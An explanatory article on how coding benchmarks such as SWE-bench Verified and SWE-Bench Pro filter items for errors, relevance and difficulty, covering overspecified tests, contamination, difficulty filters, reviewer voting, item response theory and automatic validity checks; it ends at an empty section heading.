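# Filtering coding benchmark items for errors, relevance and difficulty

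## What a coding benchmark item is and why items are removed

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write software. Each problem comes with an automatic grader, usually a program that runs the model's code and checks the results. The score is most often the percentage of problems the model solves.

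Builders of large benchmarks usually collect existing problems, such as bug reports or contest questions, rather than write new ones. They discard a good part of what they collect because many candidates contain mistakes, have little to do with programming or are so easy that every model solves them. The score covers only the remaining problems, so interpreting it requires knowing what the builders removed and how they decided.

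### The parts of an item

Each problem in a coding benchmark is called an item, or task. It has an instruction, which describes what the model should do, and an environment, which is the software in which the model works and its code runs. The environment includes the project's files, the right version of the programming language and the necessary libraries. For grading, the builders withhold a reference solution (a known correct answer) and hidden tests from the model. The tests are short programs that run the model's code and check whether it does what it should.

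In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) got all of this with little effort from GitHub, a website where software projects keep and discuss their code. A user who finds a bug in a project writes an *issue*. A developer answers with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge or refuse. Careful developers include tests in the pull request. The issue text can therefore serve as the instruction, and the repository (the project's complete files) just before the change as the environment. The developer's code change becomes the reference solution, or "gold patch", and the developer's tests become the hidden tests.

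The item django-11099 is one of the simplest. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and it checks new usernames against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported on Django's own issue tracker that the pattern ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break is accepted. Grosse suggested marking the start and end of the pattern with `\A` and `\Z` instead. The pull request on GitHub replaced only the `$`, in two validators, because its author found that the start needed no change. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's test file, includes the matching tests, which require each validator to reject "trailingnewline" followed by a line break.

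A model that attempts this item gets the issue text and the old Django code, and writes a patch. The grading program then restores the old code, adds the tests from the pull request, applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. The *evaluation tests*, which SWE-bench labels FAIL_TO_PASS, fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. In this item, they are the tests that try the line break. The *regression tests*, labeled PASS_TO_PASS, pass both before and after the fix, and they catch a patch that breaks something else, such as Django's rule on minimum password length. The model resolves the item only if every test in both sets passes, and its resolve rate is the share of items it resolves. On django-11099, Grosse's version of the pattern passes, as the merged one does, because the tests check only which usernames the pattern accepts.

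Jimenez and colleagues also describe an item that their own model, SWE-Llama, failed. The issue was that Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, ignored a formatting setting in one section of its output when the setting was on. SWE-Llama edited the right function but wrote it as though the setting were always on. A hidden test produced documentation with the setting off and the output was wrong, so the item rightly counted as unresolved.

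Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files, which left 11,407. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped every candidate that failed to install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 benchmark items. The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the reference solution edits about 33 of them. The median item has 51 regression tests but only one evaluation test, so whether a patch counts as fixing the reported problem often depends on a single test. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, resolved 1.96% of the items.

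### Where candidates come from

Other benchmarks draw on other pools, and each kind of pool has its typical flaw.

Hand-written functions tend to come with too few tests. HumanEval, the best-known set of this kind, has 164 functions with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) checked the answers of six models by hand and found 19 wrong solutions that had passed every test. A later version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 test cases per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

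Contest problems have precise statements, but some allow several correct outputs, and a grader that compares each output with one stored answer will fail correct programs. Contest sites handle these problems with a *checker*, which *CodeContests+* (2025) defines as a program that determines whether a contestant's output is correct. The benchmark in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that needs a special checker.

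When a benchmark item comes from a repository issue, its instruction and tests may not match, because developers wrote both for colleagues who could ask questions. Some issues also rely on images, which a model that reads only text can't see. Images appear in the issue text of 2% of all SWE-bench items, but 32% of those from the plotting library matplotlib.

Questions on programming forums such as Stack Overflow are often off-topic for a coding test because the person asking wants an explanation or a recommendation rather than code.

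Items generated by a language model may have malformed test inputs or gaps in their tests that nobody has noticed, because nobody has ever solved the items. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that generates contest problems, uses one program to discard invalid inputs and another to build inputs that should make wrong or slow solutions fail.

Writing a benchmark from scratch does not prevent all errors. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote and reviewed the instructions themselves, and found underspecified instructions in 29 of its 113 tasks. These instructions omit something that a solver needs to know and cannot reasonably infer.

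### Three reasons for removal

The most obvious reason to remove an item is that it contains an error. Suppose the instruction is to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and a hidden test passes only if the function returns the text "no data" for an empty list. Because the instruction doesn't specify that text, a good programmer might return zero or raise an exception instead, and fail the test.

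An item can also be error-free but irrelevant. The question "In which year did Python 3 appear?" has one right answer, which a program can check, but a model can answer it without being able to write code.

Items may also be removed because of their difficulty. An item that asks for a function to double a number adds the same point to every model's score, so it doesn't help distinguish between models. Once most items are this easy, the benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems all score too close to the maximum to be ranked by their scores. Benchmark builders try to delay this with a *difficulty filter*, a rule that keeps or drops items based on how often models solve them or how long people would need to solve them. An item that no model can solve doesn't help distinguish between models either, though that may change with the next generation of models.

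### False rejection and false acceptance

A faulty grader can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* lowers scores by marking a correct solution as wrong, as in the "no data" example. A *false acceptance* raises scores by marking a wrong solution as correct, usually because the tests never try the case in which the solution breaks.

For contest problems, builders can measure both, because contestants have already submitted many programs of known quality. *AetherCode* (2025) does so with two rates:

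- true positive rate = correct solutions that pass ÷ all correct solutions
- true negative rate = incorrect solutions that fail ÷ all incorrect solutions

The false rejection rate is 1 minus the first rate, and the false acceptance rate is 1 minus the second. *AetherCode*'s tests make neither error on the solutions its builders collected. This is a high standard, but the tests may still miss kinds of mistakes that the collection doesn't include. Adding tests generally reduces false acceptances. In *OJBench* (2025), all models' scores fell as the builders added test cases.

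Repository items rarely permit this sort of measurement because a project normally has only one accepted fix for a bug. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that false rejections are also harder to prove than false acceptances. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong, or it may be right and the test unfair. To find out which, someone has to compare the patch with an informally worded issue.

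Sometimes the tests are sound and the environment causes the false rejection. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 items that professional developers selected from SWE-bench. The research group Epoch AI gives results for only 484 of them on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, leaving out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, for instance because a test needs network access.

### Why tests for one fix make poor graders

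A developer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that this fix works. The developer knows what the new code looks like and has no reason to allow for code that somebody else might have written. SWE-bench and its successors use those tests to judge solvers who have seen neither the fix nor the discussion around it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives this as the reason tests from pull requests can be too strict.

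The result is often an *overspecified test*, which requires a detail that the instruction leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu give the example of django-16667, in which a form for entering dates crashes on a very large number. According to the issue, the form should stop crashing, but the test passes only if the code returns exactly the string "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a worse case from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The person who reported the issue noted that a function ignores one of its options and asked whether they were missing something. To pass, a solution must issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request.

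Names cause the same problem. The tests for pylint-4551, an item described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A solution that gives the function another name fails before any test checks its behaviour. The original author chose the name freely, as *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) observes of such cases, but the test makes it a requirement. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this problem and removed items whose tests produced errors typical of missing names when run on the old code. The pylint item still passed that check, and the developers who later selected SWE-bench Verified did not remove it. Adding the name to the instruction would make the item fair, but such hints can give away part of the solution.

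A pull request may also fix more than the issue describes. The one behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fail even when they make the requested fix.

Tests with this origin can also be too lenient, since a developer may check only the case at hand. OpenAI found that incomplete fixes could pass for this reason in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. It also found overly strict tests, underspecified instructions and instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

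### Demanding or broken

Models fail both hard items and broken ones, so scores alone cannot distinguish them. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) identified 85 items in SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading systems had solved. They examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid by a deliberately strict standard, so most of the 40 were merely hard. Discarding every unsolved item would remove the items that can still show progress, while keeping them all would leave many unfair items in the benchmark.

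An item can also be flawed even if a model has solved it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the instruction does not explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's release history. OpenAI took this as a sign of *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid with public code, and SWE-bench itself distributes the reference solutions in its data files.

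### What depends on the scores

AI companies publish coding scores when they release models, and researchers use them to follow progress. OpenAI also uses the scores in safety decisions. Its Preparedness Framework describes how it tracks dangerous capabilities. In 2024, the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of the tests for that ability. OpenAI paid for a review of the benchmark because it suspected that impossible items made models look less capable than they were. In a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because false rejections can lead a company to release a system that is more capable than it believes.

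In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later that year it withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. By then, leading models' scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% passes at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solves every sound one.

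## How removing items changes a score

Flawed items push every model's score away from its real ability, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the error. In the simplest case, a flawed item either rejects every solution or accepts every solution. Let f be the share of items that reject everything, w the share that accept everything, and p the model's true resolve rate, meaning the share of sound items it solves. The score is then

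S = (1 − f − w)p + w

The model earns (1 − f − w)p on the sound items and w on the items that accept anything.

For example, if f = 0.20, w = 0.05 and p = 0.90, then S = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.725, so a model that solves 90% of sound items scores 72.5%. A perfect model would score 80%, and a model that can't program at all would score 5%. Removing both kinds of flawed item restores the correct 90%. Removing only the items that accept everything lowers the score further, to 71%, while removing only those that reject everything raises it to 90.6%, which is slightly too high.

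Such flaws also narrow the score gaps between models. In the example, the formula multiplies every true resolve rate by 0.75, so a real lead of 4 percentage points appears as 3, but the order of the models stays the same.

### Why real flawed items don't fit the formula

The formula assumes that a flawed item gives every solution the same result, but the high scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that models pass many flawed items. A model may guess the detail that an overspecified test requires, infer it from the rest of the code or recall it from training, as Aggarwal and Hu point out.

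Many items are only partly broken. The overly strict test for django-16667 still passes any fix that happens to return "0-0-0". To allow for this, let g be the pass rate on the items with overly strict tests:

S = (1 − f − w)p + fg + w

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and both labeled 117 of the 500 items overspecified. The 30 best public submissions resolve 31% of those items on average and 88% of the rest, which gives an overall average of about 75%. If the submissions resolved none of the 117 items, the overall average would be 67%.

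Flaws are also more common in difficult items. The two judges flagged 13% of the items that human annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes to fix, and 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. Removing flagged items therefore makes the benchmark easier as well as fairer, so part of any rise in scores comes from removing hard problems.

### Difficulty filters concentrate flaws

No model solves an item that rejects everything, so a filter that keeps only hard items keeps all of these. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 100 that are impossible and 900 that are sound, and the builders drop every item that a certain model solves. If the model solves 80% of the sound items, 180 of them remain alongside the 100 impossible ones, and 36% of the new benchmark is flawed. If it solves 95%, only 45 sound items remain and the flawed share is 69%. At 99% it would be 92%. In general,

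flawed share after filtering = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

The result gets worse as the filtering model improves. With the 95% model as the filter, even a perfect model could score no more than 31%, so the benchmark would never look saturated. Filtering also removes items that accept any answer, because the filtering model "solves" them, and nearly all the flaws that remain lower scores.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern, although its strength depends on who judges the items. In SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the items that none of the 30 best submissions resolved, and 5% of the items that at least 90% of those submissions resolved. Brand and Denain's stricter manual review found that most unsolved items were hard rather than flawed.

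Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that defects alone do not explain failures. They used time estimates that annotators made before any of the current systems existed. Of the 51 items that none of the top ten systems resolves, annotators had expected 33% to take more than an hour and 14% to take less than 15 minutes. Of the 285 items that all ten resolve, they had expected 49% to take less than 15 minutes. Unsolved items therefore tend to be harder. But an item can be both hard and unfair, and in Aggarwal and Hu's data the top submissions resolve flagged items less often than unflagged items with the same time estimate. Among items expected to take more than an hour, they resolve 16% of the flagged ones and 68% of the others.

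Flawed items are concentrated among failures, which limits what auditors can learn from reviewing failures alone, such as the SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. In the example with the 95% model, an auditor who reads only the failed items finds that 69% are flawed, although the rate in the whole pool is 10%. Multiplying 69% by the share of items that failed, 14.5%, recovers the 10% only because the example has no flaws among the solved items. In a real benchmark, some solved items are also flawed, because their tests are weak or because their tests are strict and the model guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. To estimate the overall rate, auditors also have to read a random sample of the items that models pass.

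### Combining the votes of several reviewers

Benchmark builders who have several people check each item must decide how many flags are needed to remove it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items are flawed, and three reviewers work independently. Each reviewer catches 60% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones. If one flag is enough for removal, a flawed item stays in the benchmark only when all three reviewers miss it, with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. A sound item stays only when none of them flags it, with probability 0.85³, or 61%. The results for the other rules are calculated in the same way.

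| Rule for removal | Flawed items kept | Sound items kept | Total kept | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer flags the item | 19 | 430 | 449 | 4% |
| At least two flag it | 106 | 657 | 763 | 14% |
| All three flag it | 235 | 698 | 933 | 25% |

The any-flag rule discards 270 sound items to remove 281 flawed ones, but it still gives the more accurate score. If the flawed items reject every solution, a model with a true resolve rate of 90% scores 86% on the 449 items it keeps and 78% on the 763. However, reviewers may wrongly flag complicated items more often than simple ones, which would make the remaining set easier than the pool.

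The weakest assumption here is that reviewers make mistakes independently. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges on 94 items that they had good reason to think sound. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 17 of them and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would share fewer than one false flag on average. They shared 4, so GPT wrongly flagged every item that Claude did. Requiring both models to agree therefore removed most of GPT's false flags but none of Claude's. Human reviewers who share a background may also misread an issue in the same way, in which case a third vote adds less than the table suggests.

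### When the order of models changes

Removing items reverses the order of two models only if the removed items favored one of them strongly enough. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 items are flawed. Model A solves 64 of the 80 sound items and passes 12 of the flawed ones because it has memorized the original fixes, for a score of 76%. Model B solves 70 sound items and passes 2 flawed ones, for 72%. Without the flawed items, B leads 87.5% to 80%. Because the flawed items are a fifth of the benchmark, removing them changes the order only if A's lead on them is more than four times B's lead on the rest. Here A leads by 50 percentage points on the flawed items, and B leads by 7.5 on the rest.

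When models have close scores, changing far fewer items can reorder them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the set was revised. Some grading faults affect models unequally for reasons unrelated to skill. One grader they examined accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalizes models that tend to write the cents.

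Filtering by difficulty can reverse the ranking of two models when one is better at easy items and the other at hard ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this effect. It places each item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the two models' scores can differ by at most L × W from one set of items to another. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes as difficulty rises, and W is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to turn one set's mix of difficulties into the other's.

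Suppose the gap between two models changes by at most 5 percentage points for every 0.1 on the scale, so that L = 0.5, and a filter shifts the mix by W = 0.1. The gap in their scores can then change by at most 5 points. A model that leads by 6 points stays ahead, but one that leads by 3 might not. The theorem assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on difficulty, so it doesn't cover items that one model has memorized.

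On SWE-bench Verified, the items that are hard for some systems are largely hard for others too. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) measured an item's difficulty as the share of systems that fail it. It split 125 systems into two groups in four ways: by the company behind the model, by scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent), by submission date and by overall performance. The rank correlations between the two groups' difficulty orders ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orders. Liu and colleagues found that the strongest systems also solve mostly the same items. In a typical pair of these systems, the better one solves 93.5% of the items the other solves, compared with the 77.4% expected from their scores alone.

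With this much agreement, dropping easy items should mostly lower all scores together, but experiments on question-answering tests have had mixed results. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) reports almost unchanged rankings, while Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found unstable ones. Rankings are most sensitive at the top of a leaderboard. Among the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified, the median gap between adjacent entries is one item, so almost any correction will reorder some of them.

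### The cost of a smaller set

A score from fewer items is less certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The typical size of this chance variation is the standard error, which for a pass rate p on N items is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

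An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. For the same score on 50 items, it runs from 68.9% to 91.1%, which is about three times as wide.

With few items, even these intervals overstate the precision of a score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many benchmarks with known true pass rates. At 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when a model solves all or none of the items, which wrongly implies that its true pass rate is known exactly. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that avoids this problem. The Wilson interval is 67.0% to 88.8% for 40 solved items out of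 50, and 92.9% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

In the example with three reviewers, a strict filter keeps 449 items instead of 763. This widens the interval from about ±3.0 to ±3.2 points but reduces the error caused by flawed items from 12 points to 4. A larger set would reduce chance variation but not the error from flawed items.

Comparing two models takes more items than measuring one. Liu and colleagues calculate that if each model had its own random sample, the smallest difference testers could reliably detect would be about 23 points with 50 items and 8.2 points with 500. Benchmarks give all models the same items, so testers can compare two models item by item. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this can reveal differences several times smaller, because much of the variation between items affects both models equally.

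In such a paired comparison, only the items on which the two models disagree carry information. Let b be the number that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves. Liu and colleagues give the approximate condition for a significant difference as

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c)

Neighboring entries in the top 30 of SWE-bench Verified typically have different results on 61 items. For the difference in their scores to be statistically significant, one entry would need to lead by more than 15 items, or about 3 percentage points, and no neighboring pair has a gap close to that size.

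Dropping items that every top system solves, or that none does, can't separate these systems any better, because it changes neither b nor c. Liu and colleagues removed the 291 items on which the top 20 systems all had the same result. The spread of scores among the top 30 more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but none of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly before or after. The filtered benchmark costs less to run but doesn't rank the systems more reliably.

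A small set can also lack items in some range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues found a gap covering 15% of the difficulty scale in a 50-item subset of SWE-bench. If a new model improves only on problems in that range, its score may not change, even if testers repeat the run many times.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a set of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of every test taker and the properties of every item at the same time. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ solves an item is

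P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it, and no longer the number of solved items. The *discrimination* a is how steeply the chance of solving the item rises with ability. Suppose one model's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty and another's is one unit below. With a = 2, their chances are 88% and 12%, so the item separates them well. With a = 0.2, their chances are 55% and 45%, so it barely separates them.

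Sun and colleagues prefer this kind of estimate to a plain failure rate, because a strong model's failure is more informative about an item. *DualEval* (2026) applied the theory to 18 models' results on coding problems. All 18 solved a problem about finding where a value belongs in a sorted list, and none solved the hardest problem, so neither helps rank the models. Only the 5 strongest models passed another problem, so it separated them very well from the rest.

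A simpler discrimination index needs no fitted curve. *Learning More from Less* (2026) takes an item's pass rate among the 27% of models with the highest total scores and subtracts its pass rate among the 27% with the lowest. With 100 models, each group has 27. If 24 of the top group and 5 of the bottom group solve an item, its discrimination is 0.89 − 0.19 = 0.70. If 3 of the top group and 15 of the bottom group solve it, its discrimination is −0.44.

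A negative value suggests that something is wrong with the item. Suppose a task asks for a function that recognizes leap years, but a faulty test expects 1900 to be one. Weak models that count every fourth year as a leap year pass, while strong models that correctly exclude most century years fail. A weak model may also pass an item that strong models fail because it has memorized the answer, as *DualEval* suggests happened with some of its items. The sign is important, but *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that some widely used item statistics ignore it.

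*ACES* (2026) applies the idea to single tests. It calls a test misleading if correct programs are less likely to pass it than incorrect ones. By this measure, a faulty test that rejects a few correct programs but many more incorrect ones still helps to rank solutions, even though it makes individual scores wrong.

Truong and colleagues used such statistics to search for errors in nine benchmarks. They proved that if a single total score captures what a benchmark measures, correlations between its items should not be negative. They ranked the items by their average correlation with the rest and had experts read the 50 most suspicious ones in each benchmark. Up to 84% of these had real flaws. They also combined three statistics on GSM8K. Requiring all three to flag an item gave fewer false alarms but missed more errors than accepting a flag from any one, the same trade-off as with human reviewers.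 The proof applies only if the benchmark measures one ability, so an item that needs an unusual skill can have negative correlations without being flawed.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, reached higher precision with 114 models and nearly 21,000 items. Their version of the curve adds a floor, the chance of success by guessing, and a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model succeeds. They fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. If the falling curve fits better, the stored answer is probably wrong. Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabeled. A language model supplied the labels for this check, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the models under study.

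The method needs many models to be precise. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. The method can also flag a good trick question as an error. If weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the results look like those of a mislabeled item. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to read the item, not as proof of an error.

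Neither study tested models on writing code for a repository, where the method has another limitation. If an item rejects every solution, all models get the same result on it, so it has no correlation with anything. Liu and colleagues had to leave out 32 of the 500 items when they fitted a curve to SWE-bench Verified, because all 134 submissions had the same result on them. They also allowed only positive values for discrimination, so their fit could not have revealed an item that weak systems pass more often than strong ones.

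## Automatic checks made while a benchmark is built

Simply running each candidate item reveals many flaws, so builders do automatic checks before they pay anyone to read the items. They build the environment, run the tests on the reference solution and on a solution that does nothing, repeat the runs, and drop duplicates.

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, ran most of these checks on CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. They were training small language models to judge whether code is correct, using test results as the correct answers, so faulty tests would have trained the models to judge wrongly. Of the 230 Java tasks, 20 had a reference solution that failed its own tests. In 9 others, a function with an empty body passed the tests, and in 17 more, a function that only returned a fixed value such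 as 0 did. Another 3 gave different results when the same solution was run again. Removing all of these left 181 tasks.

These flaws can make scores too high or too low. On CoderEval's original 230 tasks, a program that wrote only empty and dummy functions would score 11%, while a model that reproduced every reference solution would score at most 91%. CoderEval was unusually faulty, though. The empty, dummy and repeat checks removed only 3 of 544 tasks from Java versions of two older benchmarks, all because their results were unstable.

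### Building the environment

Builders usually store an environment as a Docker image, a file from which any machine can start the same isolated system. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) counts an environment as valid if the project is correctly installed from source and its tests pass with few or no failures.

*SWE-Bench++* (2025) accepts test failures that don't come from the installation, such as those caused by a bug in the project, a missing password or the lack of a graphics card. A missing system library or a crashing compiler means the environment is broken. The output must also list individual tests, and the run must cover all the tests it was supposed to, because otherwise a run that stopped early could look like a success.

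This step discards many sound candidates. SetUpAgent, the tool in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), built correct environments for only 20–30% of repositories, and within those for 55–75% of the items. In three of the five failures its developers examined, the only documented way to run the tests was to start Docker containers, which the tool can't do. A benchmark built this way will contain too little software that is hard to install, such as systems that need several services running at once.

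An environment built for the old code may also lack something the fix needs, such as a new library, so the reference solution fails even though it is correct. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) avoids this by preparing separate environments for the code before and after the fix.

A successful build is no evidence that the tests are fair or the instruction complete.

### Running the reference solution

If an item's reference solution fails its tests, the solution, the tests or the environment must be wrong. *EvolveNet* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, ran the reference solutions to 400 problems from the data-science benchmark DS-1000 and replaced 39 problems whose solutions failed, mostly because the libraries Matplotlib, TensorFlow and PyTorch are sensitive to the environment. The reference solutions to all 80 items it selected from SWE-bench Verified passed.

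For repository items, builders also check that at least one test goes from failing to passing once the fix is applied, as in SWE-bench. *SWE-Factory* (2025) automates this check with the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, with zero meaning success. The method works well, but it also admits items whose tests crash on the old code instead of failing properly. The tests in these items, such as one from the Python library attrs, depend on a detail of the fix that the instruction doesn't give, so a model has to guess it.

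A reference solution that passes on the builders' machine may fail on another. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three benchmarks that ask models to make code faster, and reran the reference solutions on several machines. A few didn't run at all, for instance because they used instructions that only some processors have. The others often failed to deliver the promised speed-up:

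| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference always faster than the old code | Still meets the benchmark's own inclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

In SWE-Perf, the median reference solution changed running time by 0.03%, while the typical variation between runs was 1.4 percentage points. Most of its tasks therefore have no measurable speed-up for a model to match.

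Reference solutions can also stop working after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, although reviewers had checked it extensively before release. In 12 of the 28, something outside the task had changed, such as a package version or a web page. The simplest way to find these cases is to rerun the reference solutions from time to time.

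Eight of the tasks had environment problems, including limits on memory, disk space or time that were too tight. A reference solution that barely fits within a limit passes the check, but a correct solution that is slightly slower fails. Buchanan and colleagues therefore set such limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests need.

### Empty and dummy solutions

A solution that does nothing should fail an item's tests. If it passes, the tests are too weak to measure anything. SWE-bench has this check built in because it requires at least one test to fail on the original code, which is what a model submits if it changes nothing.

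Benchmarks of single functions need a separate check. In Java, a function that must return a value won't compile with an empty body, so the empty solution is useful only for functions that return nothing. For the rest, Crupi and colleagues wrote dummies that return 0, null or another value of the right type. For example, if a function should count the failed logins in a log file and the only test uses a log with no failed logins, the dummy that returns 0 passes.

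The check can also flag items in which doing nothing is the right response. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a customer may ask for a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader mainly checks that the database hasn't changed. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. Checking the agent's reply as well is better than removing these tasks, because removing them would leave few cases in which an agent should refuse.

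This check catches only the weakest tests. If the builders of the login task add a log with one failed login, the dummy fails, but a function that returns 1 for any log with failed logins still passes. To detect that kind of weakness, builders need more realistic wrong solutions.

### Repeated runs

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the test is flaky. Builders therefore have to run the test several times.

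*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports flaky tests in 34 items of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset of SWE-bench. In 30 of them, the reference solution passed on some runs and failed on others. In the other 4, the researchers saw this only with solutions written by models, so rerunning the tests on the reference solution would not have revealed the problem. Another item was flaky on some machines and stable on others. The researchers ran the tests 11 times on each solution to these items and took the majority result.

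Running each test a few times misses most of those that fail only occasionally. If a test fails at random in one run out of ten, three runs will all give the same result 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and even 11 runs will do so 31% of the time. But a majority vote over 11 runs would wrongly fail a correct solution only about 3 times in 10,000.

Flaky tests can also make a worthless item look valid. Suppose a test unrelated to the bug fails at random 10% of the time. If the builders run it once before and once after the fix, there is a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) that it fails first and then passes, and they will mistake it for an evaluation test. *MemDev-Bench* describes an earlier pipeline that runs each test once on the old code and three times on the fixed code, which lowers the chance only to 7%. *MemDev-Bench* runs each test three times on both versions, which lowers it to 0.07%.

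Repetition can't reveal a test that gives the same wrong result every time.

### Duplicates

A duplicate gives one problem extra weight in the score. It also makes the score look more precise than it is, because the standard error formula counts the copies as separate items.

Duplicates are common when builders combine existing benchmarks. *ContextBench* (2026) started with 4,497 tasks from four benchmarks of GitHub issues. The builders first removed exact copies by matching repository names and issue numbers, which left 3,981 tasks. To find near-copies, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They removed tasks whose similarity to another task exceeded 0.90 (1 means identical) and checked borderline cases by hand. This left 3,100 tasks, so almost a third of the original pool was removed as duplicates.

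Simpler methods compare words instead of meanings. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of web page generation, first removed exact copies and texts with almost the same SimHash, a short fingerprint that changes little when a text changes little. This reduced 1,000 requests to 965. A comparison that gives more weight to rare words then removed one more.

Problems with similar wording aren't always the same. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025), which describes a training set, gives the example of two sorting problems with different constraints. Its pipeline therefore passes pairs with a similarity above 0.90 to a language model to check again. Missed duplicates are harder to correct, because if two users describe the same bug in very different words, the similarity may be too low for anyone to compare their reports.

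### SWE-rebench V2

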